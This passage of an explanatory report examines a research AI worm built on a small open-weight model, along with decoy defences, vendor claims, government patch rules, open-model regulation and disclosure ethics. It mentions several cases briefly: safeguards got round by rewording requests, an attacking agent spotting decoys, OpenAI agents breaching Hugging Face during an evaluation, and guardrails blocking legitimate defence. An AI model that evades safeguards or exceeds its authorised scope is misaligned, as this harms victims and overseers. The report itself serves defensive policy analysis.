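Ghifiardi also found a problem that companies using AI agents would share. The system blocked a legitimate agent that had the correct key in its instructions but used the decoy key instead. The usual assumption that only intruders touch decoys may therefore be wrong for AI agents, so Ghifiardi recommends temporary, limited blocks.

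In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026) diverted attackers to an isolated copy of a website. An AI defender read the site's code in advance and planted decoys. Once an attacker touched a decoy or was otherwise detected, the system sent all of that attacker's later requests to the copy. The attackers were Claude Opus 4.8 and ARTEX, an attack framework that criminals and spies have used in real intrusions.

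| Attacker and tasks | Real sites compromised without the defence | Real sites compromised with it |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, 40 tasks | 26 | 5 |
| ARTEX, the same 40 tasks | 20 | 0 (31 valid runs) |
| ARTEX, 20 new tasks | 15 | 0 |

The researchers had designed the defence around Opus 4.8 and the 40 tasks, so the last row is the fairest test. In about half of the defended ARTEX runs, the attack worked on the copy while the real site remained intact. This suggests diversion can protect a site whose flaw has not been fixed. Planning the decoys typically cost a little over $2 per site.

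The method would be harder to use against a worm. It has to recognise the attacker's later requests, and Roh and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who changes identity would start again as a new client. A worm attacks from each machine it infects, so the system would have to catch each one separately. Those machines might also belong to employees, whose own requests would then go to the fake copy.

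The Toronto worm might be worse at avoiding decoys than Ghifiardi's agent was. That agent had one objective and could ignore everything else once it found a path there, whereas the worm tries to take every host it can. But an attacker could tell a worm to avoid suspected traps. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) cites an attacking agent that identified open-source decoys 97% of the time when given specific clues and 19% of the time without them. Decoys based on widely available software may therefore become much less useful once attackers look for them.

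### What security vendors said

Wilkes, of Aikido Security, warned TechTarget readers not to waste resources on products marketed as defenses against AI malware, and said "all the boring controls remain the path to mitigation". Several vendors were already using the Toronto worm to promote products, though most of these products provide those same controls.

ColorTokens' *Autonomous, Adaptive AI Worms Are Here. Are You Breach Ready Yet?* recommends microsegmentation, which the company sells, and ends by inviting readers to get in touch. Its best argument is that organisations should "make the unpatched unreachable", which fairly summarises what segmentation does. But it also describes a worm that hides and spreads "at machine speed", although the prototype did not hide and did not spread that fast.

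Aviatrix, which sells network security for cloud systems, matched its product categories to stages of the attack and wrote that each stage "may have been constrained". It also estimated three days of downtime and a $500,000 loss, but it's unclear who these figures apply to, because the prototype has never had a victim outside a laboratory.

ReversingLabs promotes its analysis of finished software as a way to catch malicious or vulnerable code. It argues that a worm which "rewrites itself against every host" defeats tools that look for known patterns. The Toronto worm writes a new attack for each host, but it mostly copies its own program unchanged, so conventional tools might recognise that program once researchers had a sample. Software analysis could find some of the flaws a worm uses, but not a default password or an insecure setting.

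The largest security firms appear to have said little about the Toronto worm itself, and have promoted their products as defenses against AI attacks in general. Akamai calls its segmentation product an "ideal control" against threats driven by language models. In its *Breach Containment Demo*, Illumio uses Mythos to sell segmentation and promises customers that "you can stop the spread". Guan and colleagues claim only that segmentation would limit the spread.

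CrowdStrike's *To Stop AI-Powered Adversaries, Defenders Must Fight Fire with Fire* promotes an AI security analyst, and in November the company introduced AI Kill Switch, a product for agents that "go rogue". Both come closer to what Wilkes warned about, because CrowdStrike gives AI as the main reason to buy them. They may still be useful, since the case for faster responses does not depend on who sells the tools.

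Vendors' commercial interest in segmentation doesn't make the advice wrong, and the university researchers, who have no segmentation product to sell, also recommend it. But no vendor appears to have tested its product against the Toronto worm, whose code the team keeps private. A company that already owns firewalls could use them to separate its old devices and GPU machines before deciding what else to buy.

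## What governments said and did

No official or legislator in Canada or the United States appears to have publicly discussed the Toronto worm by name between June and early December 2026, though officials and legislators in both countries said a great deal about AI-assisted hacking in general. Six cyber security agencies issued a joint warning about frontier models in June, and the US government ordered its agencies to fix the most dangerous software flaws within three days.

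### What Canadian officials knew

Some Canadian officials heard about the worm before the public did. In the preprint, Guan and colleagues report disclosing the threat to "several Government of Canada entities". On their web page, they describe these as national science, security and defence bodies, and say they asked for advice on publishing the work without helping attackers. Sagan (2026) reported the disclosure in *U of T researchers use free AI models to create dangerous cyberattack* the day after the preprint came out.

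The team says its talks with the university and the government shaped how it contained the worm, what it published and who might get access to the code. But neither the preprint nor the web page names the government bodies or describes their advice. The researchers' account therefore doesn't show whether anyone in government checked the results or agreed about the danger.

The Canadian government also funded part of the research through a grant from NSERC, the federal science and engineering funding agency. NSERC gave the grant in partnership with ServiceNow and Defence Research and Development Canada, the defence department's research agency. The preprint carries a disclaimer that researchers funded this way do not represent the agency or the government. The grant does not show that the defence department asked for a worm or shares the team's opinion of it.

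### The warnings of June 2026

The joint warning came from the heads of six agencies in the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. The American copy, the NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), is dated 22 June, 20 days after the preprint.

The agencies warned that AI lowers barriers for malicious actors and shortens the time between a flaw's discovery and its exploitation. They expected frontier models to transform both attack and defence within months. They addressed boards and executives more than technical staff, and asked leaders to treat cyber security as a core business risk.

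The agencies' five practical actions were to expose fewer systems to attack, patch faster, deal with unsupported systems, tighten access controls, and prepare for breaches. They acknowledged that these actions "are not new, but are now urgent".

On 24 June the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026), whose head had signed the joint statement, issued its own statement to organisations across Canada. It warned that, because of frontier models, defenders who used to have days or weeks to react may sometimes get only a few hours, and that AI helps less skilled attackers carry out more sophisticated attacks. Its eight recommended measures include most of those in the joint statement and add central logging, segmentation and guidance for staff who use AI tools. Both statements are non-binding.

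Neither statement mentions the Toronto worm or open-weight models. The timing fits a response to Mythos as well as it fits a response to the preprint, and the Canadian centre takes part in Project Glasswing. If the centre was one of the bodies the Toronto team had told, it chose not to use the worm as an example.

Inside Privacy's *Five Eyes Cybersecurity Agencies Issue Statement Regarding AI-Related Shifts in Cybersecurity Risks* takes "frontier AI models" to mean the latest generation of advanced models. On that reading, the agencies' joint warning does not cover the worm's model, which dates from 2025 and fits on one GPU. Anyone could already obtain that model when the agencies told leaders they had months to prepare.

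The agencies may have had a wider concern. In *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren took them to mean that nobody can keep AI hacking tools from criminals any longer, partly because free models have become so useful. Uren wants governments to put more effort into tightening security than into restricting models.

Uren's main example involved commercial models, though. A young man in Ethiopia with poor technical discipline used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies, according to the security firm OALABS Research. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and he got around these by rewording his requests. Uren thinks the man could now do the same with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model. The Toronto result makes that more plausible, but this case doesn't test it.

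### The official advice and the researchers' advice

The two government lists overlap heavily with what the Toronto researchers recommended. The table combines the preprint's advice with the advice Papernot gave in the University of Toronto announcement.

| Measure | Toronto researchers | Canadian Centre for Cyber Security | Five Eyes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch quickly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Use strong authentication | Yes | Yes | Yes |
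| Use AI to find weaknesses first | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Monitor for unusual activity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Segment the network | Yes | Yes | Only isolating systems that need no exposure |
| Check every access request (zero trust) | Yes | Not named | Not named |
| Automate the testing of patches | Yes | No | No |
| Deal with unsupported systems | No | Yes | Yes |
| Rehearse the response to a breach | No | Yes | Yes |
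| Give GPU machines extra protection | No | No | No |

A company that followed the Canadian list would do most of what the Toronto team recommends, whichever model an attacker used. The list's omission of open-weight models therefore matters little to an ordinary company.

The omission matters more for governments trying to anticipate attacks. The Canadian centre follows frontier AI development partly through its contacts with AI vendors, who cannot see what people do with a downloaded model. Guan and colleagues argue that no single company controls the model, the hardware and the harness. They want policymakers and industry to test models together with their harnesses and to build detection systems around the behaviour of AI agents. Neither government statement takes up the proposal to test harnesses.

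The joint statement is less specific about stopping an attack once it is inside a network. The first action it lists is to limit unnecessary access and outside connections, which would give a worm fewer ways in from the internet. But the Toronto worm spread between machines on the same network. The agencies told leaders to plan for fast containment but did not mention segmentation, one of the main ways to achieve it. The Canadian centre did recommend segmentation, to make an attack "easier to contain and less likely to spread".

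The governments covered old equipment and preparation more thoroughly than the researchers did. Unsupported devices no longer receive patches, so advice to patch faster does not protect them. Rehearsing a response would also help against a worm that can reinfect cleaned machines, because staff would have to isolate many machines quickly.

The preprint had called the worm "a fundamentally new threat", but by September Papernot was describing the problem much as the agencies had. In an interview for the University of Toronto's *U of T researcher calls for independent testing of powerful AI models*, he said that AI is really exposing how weak existing security already is. He thought it would be easier to invest in basics, such as stronger authentication, than to hope for a sophisticated AI defence that fixes everything.

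Governments are also encouraging organisations to use AI in their defences. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security produced *Joint guidance on opportunities for artificial intelligence in cyber defence* with agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It includes questions for security teams to ask AI vendors, which could help buyers facing the sort of marketing that followed the worm.

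### Binding patch deadlines in the United States

On 10 June, eight days after the preprint, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a binding directive to federal agencies. CISA (2026) said that AI may further shorten the time between the release of a patch and an attack on the flaw it fixes. Its notice does not mention the worm.

The directive was almost certainly in preparation before the preprint appeared. CISA had already discussed the new deadlines with a few agencies, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. CISA linked the directive to President Trump's executive order on AI. The order dates from 2 June, the same day as the preprint, according to a transcript in Hendrix (2026), *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*.

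Agencies must now rank each flaw by four factors:

- whether the affected system is publicly exposed
- whether attackers are already exploiting the flaw
- whether they can fully automate the attack
- whether it lets them take control of the system.

Agencies have three days to fix a flaw that meets all four conditions. They must also check whether anyone broke in before the fix, which is useful against a worm because a patch does not remove a copy that is already running. Nextgov/FCW's *CISA directive revamps how agencies prioritize vulnerable systems* (2026) reports a 60-day limit for lower-priority flaws. Agencies can leave some flaws until the next major upgrade if the system is not exposed, nobody is known to be exploiting the flaw and attackers cannot automate the attack.

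CISA found that 1% of vulnerability instances at one large agency fell into the three-day group and that more than 60% could wait for an upgrade. This is close to Herbert-Voss's advice to focus on the flaws that matter to an attacker. Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, said CISA chose three days over 24 hours because it thought agencies could meet the three-day deadline.

Tod Beardsley of the security company runZero, who used to run CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws, doubted that more than a hundred agencies could keep up. He expected three-day deadlines to be frequent. That is compatible with CISA's 1% figure, since an agency with 200,000 instances to deal with would have 2,000 urgent ones.

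Agencies and companies have been slow to fix flaws. CISA's officials cited Verizon's finding that organisations fully fixed 26% of the flaws in the catalogue in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time for a full fix was 43 days, about six times as long as one of the Toronto runs. Fixing flaws within three days would be a large improvement, though the first attacker to target the Marimo flaw needed less than ten hours.

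The focus on publicly exposed systems works better against an attacker coming from the internet than against a worm already inside a network. On an internal server, a flaw like the two Linux ones in the Toronto experiment would not meet all four conditions, so an agency might have longer to fix it.

The question about automation is also harder to answer once a model can write its own attacks. An agency might put off fixing a flaw because nobody has published a tool that exploits it, but an adaptive worm doesn't need one. The law firm Wiley points out in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* that the guidance also does not cover flaws that attackers exploit before CISA adds them to its catalogue.

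The matching rules for cloud providers are more cautious about automation. FedRAMP (2026), which certifies cloud services for federal use, requires providers to assume that attackers can automate an exploit unless there is evidence otherwise. It had planned to make its new rules mandatory in June 2027, with a grace period until January 2028. After CISA's directive, it moved the start to 7 December 2026 and the end of the grace period to 7 March 2027. Providers that do not comply by then will lose their certification.

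Federal agencies also had until 7 December to begin meeting CISA's new deadlines, so the timetable had not taken full effect six months after the preprint. CISA was already setting short deadlines for particular emergencies. On Tuesday 27 October, DiMolfetta (2026) reported one such order in *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*. PHP is a programming language that many websites use.

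CISA can only encourage organisations outside the federal government and its cloud providers to follow the same approach. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck told CyberScoop that India and the United Kingdom had issued similar guidance.

### What Congress discussed

A US House subcommittee held a hearing on AI and cyber security on 4 June, two days after the preprint appeared. The witnesses did not mention the Toronto worm in their opening statements, but several made points that apply to it. Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, said that small water, healthcare and local government operators might now be worth an attacker's time. Sandra Joyce, head of Google's threat intelligence group, said criminals did not need new models, because one criminal had already built a harness and written an exploit without them.

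The members were more interested in where open-weight models come from. Andy Ogles, who chaired the hearing, worried that the world would come to depend on cheap Chinese models. In a warning on 8 September, the NSA, the FBI and CISA accused Chinese companies of large-scale distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a more capable one.

At the hearing, Representative Vince Fong asked how a rural hospital or water district could keep up with thousands of AI-generated findings, a problem that the June statements leave largely to individual organisations. Jack Cable, a former CISA adviser who runs the security company Corridor, wanted software makers to prevent more flaws before selling their products. Joyce suggested federal grants for critical infrastructure. The British government had already announced £90 million in new funding on 22 April as part of measures to improve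 cyber resilience, according to Parallel Parliament's *Cybersecurity*.

Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, warned that Trump's order did not stop agencies from using early access to frontier models to find software flaws and keep them for surveillance. The NSA had previously kept a flaw this way, and its exploit was later used in the WannaCry attack. Advice to patch quickly does not help if the agency that found the flaw has not told the software's maker.

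On 10 June Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill that would require CISA to update the security plans for all 16 US critical infrastructure sectors. Nextgov/FCW reported that he was concerned about AI speeding up threats to essential services. The bill would not set patch deadlines for hospitals or power companies.

### The breach in Canada

NPR's *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack* (2026) reported that officials had detected unauthorised activity in Canadian government networks over several weeks, apparently involving AI tools. The foreign ministry found a breach in its export permit system on 25 November and shut the system down until the 28th. The government warned that it might take other public services offline while it installed patches.

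The Canadian government later confirmed that the attackers had stolen data. Prime Minister Mark Carney called for international cooperation against the growing threat from AI, according to Scripps News' *Canada confirms government data stolen in cyberattack as Carney warns of AI* (2026). The government did not identify the attackers, and there is no public evidence that they used a worm.

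## Proposals for regulating open-weight models

CISA's deadlines and the Five Eyes statement dealt with how organisations protect their networks and put no limits on the models that attackers can download. Guan and colleagues think regulators would struggle to set such limits with conventional rules, because no single company controls every part of the attack. One company publishes the model, the attacker writes the harness, and the victims own the GPUs, so a rule aimed at any one provider would not cover the others.

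### What the researchers asked for

Guan and colleagues want evaluators to test a model together with a harness. Many earlier evaluations gave the model isolated puzzles and little more than a way to issue commands and read the results. Others retrained the model on hacking tasks to see how dangerous it could become. The team argues that evaluators using either method underestimate how much the harness matters.

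They also want evaluators to examine open-weight models as carefully as closed ones. Most tests of hacking ability had used commercial models, which in their view left the open-weight threat "largely unexamined". Guan and colleagues say on their web page that they ran the experiment partly to check whether policymakers had good reason to dismiss small models.

The preprint's third request, for regulation that takes account of models running on anyone's hardware, is the vaguest of the three and comes with no example. It is hard to think of a rule about running models that would restrain someone already breaking the law by releasing a worm.

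In the University of Toronto announcement, Papernot, a member of the team, said the solutions would involve "increased availability of open-source AI models of all sizes" and transparency from the companies that make the most powerful models.

Papernot did not explain how this fits with the call for regulation, but the two are compatible if testing is meant to warn defenders rather than block releases. The worm's model was already public, so withholding later models would not stop anyone with a copy from using it, but would leave researchers and defenders with fewer models to study and run themselves. The positions would conflict if a test showed that an unreleased model was dangerous, and the team has not said what should happen then.

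### Testing before release

A test would have had to take place in 2025 to affect the worm's model, and the model would probably have passed. Evaluators at the time were giving low risk ratings to much larger models, and they probably did not have a harness as specialised as the Toronto team's.

Adding a harness to the test would help, but the result would go out of date because anyone could later write a better harness for the same model. Evaluators could retest released models as harnesses improve and tell defenders what to expect, although they could not withdraw a model that failed.

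*Beyond the Binary* (2026) compares the rules in several jurisdictions and finds no common standard for deciding when developers should release advanced models openly. It proposes tiers of openness that depend on a rigorous risk assessment. Under the risk assessments of 2025, the model the worm used would probably have qualified for the most open tier.

Governments have started testing the largest open-weight models. In July, the US standards agency NIST published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which reports tests by its AI centre, CAISI, and Britain's AISI. Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, completed an attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts. NIST concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once someone directs it to and gives it network access.

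The Toronto worm did something similar in FakeCorp with a model that fits on one GPU. A testing programme that covered only the largest models would not have tested this one.

Risky Biz's *After Mythos, US Government Weighs AI Model Regulation*, published in May, before the preprint, argued that holding back the newest models for 90 days of testing would do less than officials hoped. Its reason was that a novice with Mythos is not as far ahead of an expert with an older model as people assume.

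### What the EU AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, already requires some developers to test their models. It exempts developers who publish a model's parameters, architecture and usage information under a free and open-source licence from the technical documentation that others must prepare for regulators and business customers. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data.

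The exemption does not apply to models that pose a "systemic risk". Developers must test these models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer.

A common rule of thumb gives a rough idea of which models would reach that threshold:

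training operations ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. By 2025, developers were training leading open-weight models on roughly 15 trillion tokens (Meta's Llama 3) to 36 trillion (Alibaba's Qwen3). The table gives the result as a percentage of the EU threshold.

| Parameters used per token | 15 trillion tokens | 36 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
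| 5 billion | 4.5% | 11% |
| 30 billion | 27% | 65% |
| 70 billion | 63% | 151% |
| 120 billion | 108% | 259% |

A GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory can hold about 120 billion parameters if the developer compresses each to four bits, which leaves 20 gigabytes for running the model. Many models of that size use only a few billion parameters for each token, which puts them in the top row, far below the threshold. A model that used all its parameters for each token and had a long training run could exceed it. The Toronto team has not named its model, so outsiders cannot calculate whether it does.

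The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold because of its capabilities. The Toronto result might justify this if the team told the Commission which model it used. The team invites governments to get in touch in its preprint. Designation would put new duties on the developer. The Commission can also ask a developer to recall a model, but no developer can delete copies from other people's computers.

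### Removing attack material from training data

Developers can also try to prevent a model from learning to hack. Moonshot tried this with K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026.

Moonshot noticed that the model became better at exploiting flaws as training continued. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company traced this to security material in its general training data and to security exercises in reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Moonshot removed security-related data from both stages and kept the general coding tasks.

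To measure the effect, Moonshot compared the released model with a version trained without the cuts. The test covered recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to produce a working exploit. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives these scores:

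| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

Filtering doubled the model's failure rate from 9.5% to 19% of tasks, but removed only about a sixth of its improvement over K3 (9.5 of 57.2 percentage points). Most of the rest probably came from general coding practice, which Moonshot could not cut without making the model worse at the work its customers want.

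Filtering training data from the start might do more than filtering it only in post-training, the stage that follows a model's initial training on a huge body of text. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with much more post-training, and filtering the data used at that stage can't remove what K3 had already learned.

An attacker could also restore the knowledge that filtering removes from a model's training data. A harness could supply it, as the Toronto harness did for its small model, or the attacker could retrain the model on the missing material. Removing security exercises may have a more lasting effect than removing documents, because practice is harder to replace than facts.

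Moonshot did not want open-weight models to extend the frontier of hacking ability, and it released K3.1 Pro, which still solves 81% of the tasks, because the model met that standard. According to Maier, the company said K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. This standard loosens as closed models improve. It would not have stopped the release of the worm's model, which was far behind the frontier but still good enough to break into neglected machines.

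One company's restraint also has little effect if its rivals don't follow. An attacker who wanted a more capable open-weight model than K3.1 Pro could choose V4.1-Flash, which scored higher on Moonshot's own test.

K3.1 Pro is probably too large to power a worm like Toronto's. It has nearly 3 trillion parameters, so even at four bits per parameter it would need about 19 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Moonshot's experiment shows how filtering affected this one model, and filtering could affect a small model differently.

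### Licensing and liability

Nobody appears to have proposed licensing or liability rules for open-weight models in response to the worm. Under a licensing system, developers would need a regulator's permission to publish a model. Liability rules would let developers publish a model but make them pay for some of the harm that others did with it.

Neither proposal would affect copies that people already have. A licence requirement for new models would also need a size threshold. If it covered only the largest models, the next model like the one used in the Toronto worm could be published without a licence. Covering every model that fits on a single GPU would require universities and small companies to get licences for much harmless work. Developers in other countries could ignore the requirement.

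Criminals could also get around restrictions on open-weight models by making their own models. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) mentions Xanthorox AI, a system built for hacking that appeared on criminal forums in early 2025 and runs on private equipment.

Liability would give developers a financial reason to test and filter their models. But a court would have to decide how much of a worm's damage to attribute to the model, when the attacker had written the harness and the victims had left their machines unpatched. The developer could defend itself by citing Guan and colleagues' finding that the harness limits AI attackers more than the model does. Investigators would also have to identify the model, which might be difficult if the attacker had altered it.

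### Duties on sites that host models

Most people download open-weight models from a few websites. CEPS (2026), a Brussels research institute, notes that the main platforms, GitHub and Hugging Face, are American, so the US government has more influence over them than European governments do. A law could require such sites to check a model's test results before listing it, or to remove models that a regulator considers dangerous.

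Removing the worm's model from a hosting site would make it harder to find for anyone who did not already have it. But the model is small enough to fit in one GPU's memory, so people could copy it to a cheap portable drive or share it through other sites. Removal would not affect a running worm, because each infected GPU machine can pass the model to the next.

A site could also keep records of who downloaded each model. These might help investigators if few people had downloaded the model, but would be of little use if thousands had.

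Checking models before they are listed looks more useful than removing them later, because few people have copies at that stage. The checks would still need a test that could recognise a dangerous small model.

### Restriction or openness

The wider argument about open-weight models has had little to do with the Toronto worm. Papernot and his co-authors were responding to the worm, as was Lie, who wanted broader access to Mythos but did not ask for its weights to be public. The others appear to have been speaking generally, and most had much larger models in mind.

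*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026), a September paper by Anthropic researchers, made a detailed case for caution. It found that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai, can build complete exploits by itself, as Mythos can. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, but failed against Claude models with safeguards. The researchers concluded that the release significantly increased what malicious actors can do, though they acknowledged it also helps defenders.

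Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3. Better safeguards would also have helped less than the comparison with Claude suggests, because anyone who downloads a model can retrain it to comply with harmful requests. *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk as Open-Model Fight Escalates* (2026) describes such retraining as surprisingly easy.

AISI, which has no model to sell, also warns that the growing hacking ability of open models creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", as quoted by The Decoder. Irreversibility is a good reason to act early, since a government that waits for proof of harm can't undo the release. The model the Toronto team used had been public for months before the team showed what it could do.

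Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, wants the United States to develop more open models. He has a commercial interest in them, because people who run their own models need chips. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, favours caution. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, thinks the clearest argument for openness is that it prevents a mass concentration of power.

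Lambert and Xu (2026), in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, made a similar argument on 19 June, 17 days after the preprint appeared. They called open models the only counterweight to Anthropic and OpenAI, and warned that American restrictions would push other countries towards Chinese models. They also argued that openness makes software safer because more people can find and fix its bugs. This is true of the software that runs a model, but applies less well to the model itself, because nobody can read its billions of parameters like ordinary code.

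The security researcher Joshua Saxe thinks restrictions on either open or closed models would hurt defenders more than attackers. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026), he points out that defenders are more numerous, have far more GPUs and can check software before releasing it. A worm that steals GPUs would let attackers use some of that computing power against its owners. Saxe also expected attackers to avoid closed models because providers monitor them, but the criminals and spies in Anthropic's September report used Claude anyway.

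In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation. CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, reports that Hugging Face asked a commercial frontier model for help, but the model's guardrails interfered. Hugging Face then used an open Chinese model, which worked. A commercial provider could solve this by approving trusted defenders in advance, but a company that had not applied before an attack might have to wait for approval.

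Defenders would also benefit from small models like the worm's. A company could run one on its own GPU to test its network, without sending details about it to an outside provider. The company would have to trust whoever trained the model, which is why ekr (2026) writes in a working draft that it is critical for trusted developers to offer open-weight models as well as hosted ones.

Lambert has since become less confident that open models are safe enough. He had written that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had been released with open weights in April, because GLM-5.3 was about as capable and little seemed to have changed in the month or more since its weights were released. A run of critical flaws in widely used software followed, which some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his earlier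 view but admitted he was nervous about it.

Lambert's remaining confidence comes partly from the number of steps between finding a flaw and doing harm. The research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could take files from a visitor's computer through a flaw in Firefox, but an attacker would still have to get people to visit the site. The Toronto worm goes through the steps by itself and doesn't need anyone to visit a website.

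## Whether and how such research should be published

Publishing a research result, like releasing an open-weight model, can't be undone. The Toronto team could have only warned governments privately, but it chose to publish the result and withhold the parts that would most help someone repeat it.

### The argument for going public

Guan and colleagues write on their web page that similar research is probably under way elsewhere, including among criminal and state hackers. If so, silence would mainly keep defenders from learning about the threat, and they conclude that not disclosing it "would be unethical". According to the University of Toronto announcement, Papernot felt compelled to go public as early as possible and regards publication as an act of defence.

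The team also wanted to give people experimental evidence, because a warning about small models would have been easy to dismiss without it.

The claim that others were doing similar work is the hardest part to check. The team named no criminal group or state that was building such a worm, and nobody appears to have identified one since. Legitimate researchers were working on related problems, though. A study of AI models that hack computers and copy themselves onto them appeared in May, and Anthropic published its tests on household devices later in the year. Somebody else might well have announced a similar result before long, in which case the team's silence would only have delayed the news.

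Hutchins told Live Science that the team was doing exactly what academics should do by studying a real threat under controlled conditions before criminals build it. But he also called the claim about "almost any device" misleading, so he was defending the research more than the publicity. In Scientific American, Papernot's Toronto colleague Lie called the work a "wake-up call" and a reason to develop countermeasures sooner.

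No named expert appears to have argued publicly that the team should have withheld the result, although there is a serious case for withholding it. Agee and Lahav questioned what the experiment proves, because they doubted that the worm would do as well in a defended network.

### What attackers could learn

Attackers learn from a public demonstration that an AI worm can work. Before June 2026, an attacker who thought small models were too weak had little reason to spend months writing a harness for one.

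Suppose a working worm would be worth *B* to an attacker and cost *C* to develop, and the attacker thinks the project has a probability *p* of succeeding. Leaving aside the risk of arrest, the project is worth starting if

p × B > C

If an attacker thinks a worm has a 10% chance of working, it has to be worth more than ten times its development cost to justify building it. If the preprint raises that estimate to 50%, the worm only has to be worth more than twice the cost. These probabilities are invented, but the preprint does encourage any attacker who was unsure. Redaction does little to prevent this, because the headline result is what encourages them.

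Cheek wrote that the worm "isn't a breakthrough. It's a confirmation." On that view, capable attackers learned little from the publication that they didn't already believe. This is plausible for well-funded state groups, which can run their own experiments, but a smaller criminal group may have been waiting for someone else to show that the idea works.

The preprint was less useful to defenders than to attackers, who learned that something new was possible. Defenders mostly learned that familiar advice had become more urgent, and six months later it is hard to point to a defence that exists because of the preprint.

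Nobody has reported an attack inspired by the preprint, or an organisation that fixed its servers because of it. That doesn't settle whether the preprint should have been published, because a worm takes time to build and organisations rarely explain why they fixed an old server. The benefit to people who test AI models is clearer, because they now have a published reason to examine small models with a good harness.

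Gizmodo likened the team's caution to Anthropic's limited release of Mythos. In both cases the public learned what the system could do without getting access to it. But Anthropic gave Mythos to dozens of organisations that could use it for defence. The Toronto team restricted the worm's code to its own members, so outside defenders could not use it.

### What the team withheld and promised

The preprint leaves out the model's name, the code and much of the harness, including most of its tools and part of the way it organises the model's reasoning. Guan and colleagues write that they judged each detail by how much other researchers needed it to understand the threat. They promised to release the FakeCorp test environment publicly and to work with the university on a way for vetted researchers to request the worm itself.

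| Item | Team's position in June 2026 | Public position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model's name | Withheld | No announcement |
| Code and experimental data | Private, with vetted access planned | No vetting process announced |
| Design of the harness | Described in part | No fuller description announced |
| FakeCorp test environment | Open release "upon publication" | No release announced |

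The team has not visibly kept either promise, but that doesn't mean it has broken them. The paper was under peer review in June, and "upon publication" evidently means formal publication, which does not appear to have happened. The promise of vetted access had no deadline, and the university could be granting access without announcing it.

Withholding the harness probably slows attackers more than withholding any other part, since the team considers it more important than the model's raw ability. The public version still explains in general terms why small models fail at long attacks and what help they need. A skilled attacker could learn something from that but would still have to do most of the engineering.

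The case for withholding the model's name is weaker. Knowing it would save an attacker some trial and error, but if the harness matters as much as the team believes, an attacker could probably manage with a different model. Evaluators lose more without the name, because they can't check what that model's safety tests missed. The team could avoid this trade-off by giving the name in confidence to a body such as AISI.

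### What other scientists can check

Anyone with the skill and a secure laboratory can test the general claim that a small model can drive a worm, but they would have to build a worm to do it. If several groups did this, there would be several dangerous prototypes to contain instead of one. Vetted access would reduce that risk, so the delay in granting it harms safety as well as science.

Outsiders cannot yet repeat the 15 runs to verify the specific numbers. They also cannot determine how much of the result came from the model and how much from the harness, or how closely the harness's library of guidance on attack techniques matched the weaknesses the team had planted.

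It is reasonable to check whether the harness's tools were fitted to the test environment, because the preprint credits Guan with developing both. Small research teams often divide work this way, and it is no sign of cheating. But someone who knows a network's weaknesses can easily build tools that suit them without meaning to. Testing the worm on a network designed by someone else would show whether this had happened.

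Releasing FakeCorp alone would let other researchers run existing hacking agents on it to see how hard the network is to break into, or add monitoring and measure how soon it detects an attack. The risk looks small, since attackers can already find plenty of badly configured machines to practise on.

The peer reviewers may be able to check more than the public can. The preprint repeatedly calls itself the public version of the manuscript, which suggests that a fuller one exists. But reviewers don't normally rerun a paper's experiments.

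In his September interview with the University of Toronto, Papernot complained that the public has to trust AI companies' descriptions of their systems without proof. He wants independent evaluations and clearer testing methods. Readers of the worm preprint also have to rely largely on trust, though the team has a safety reason for its secrecy and no product to protect. Papernot also mentioned cryptographic methods that let a company prove facts about a system without revealing how it works, but said they are still too expensive to use at scale.

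### The standards the team proposed

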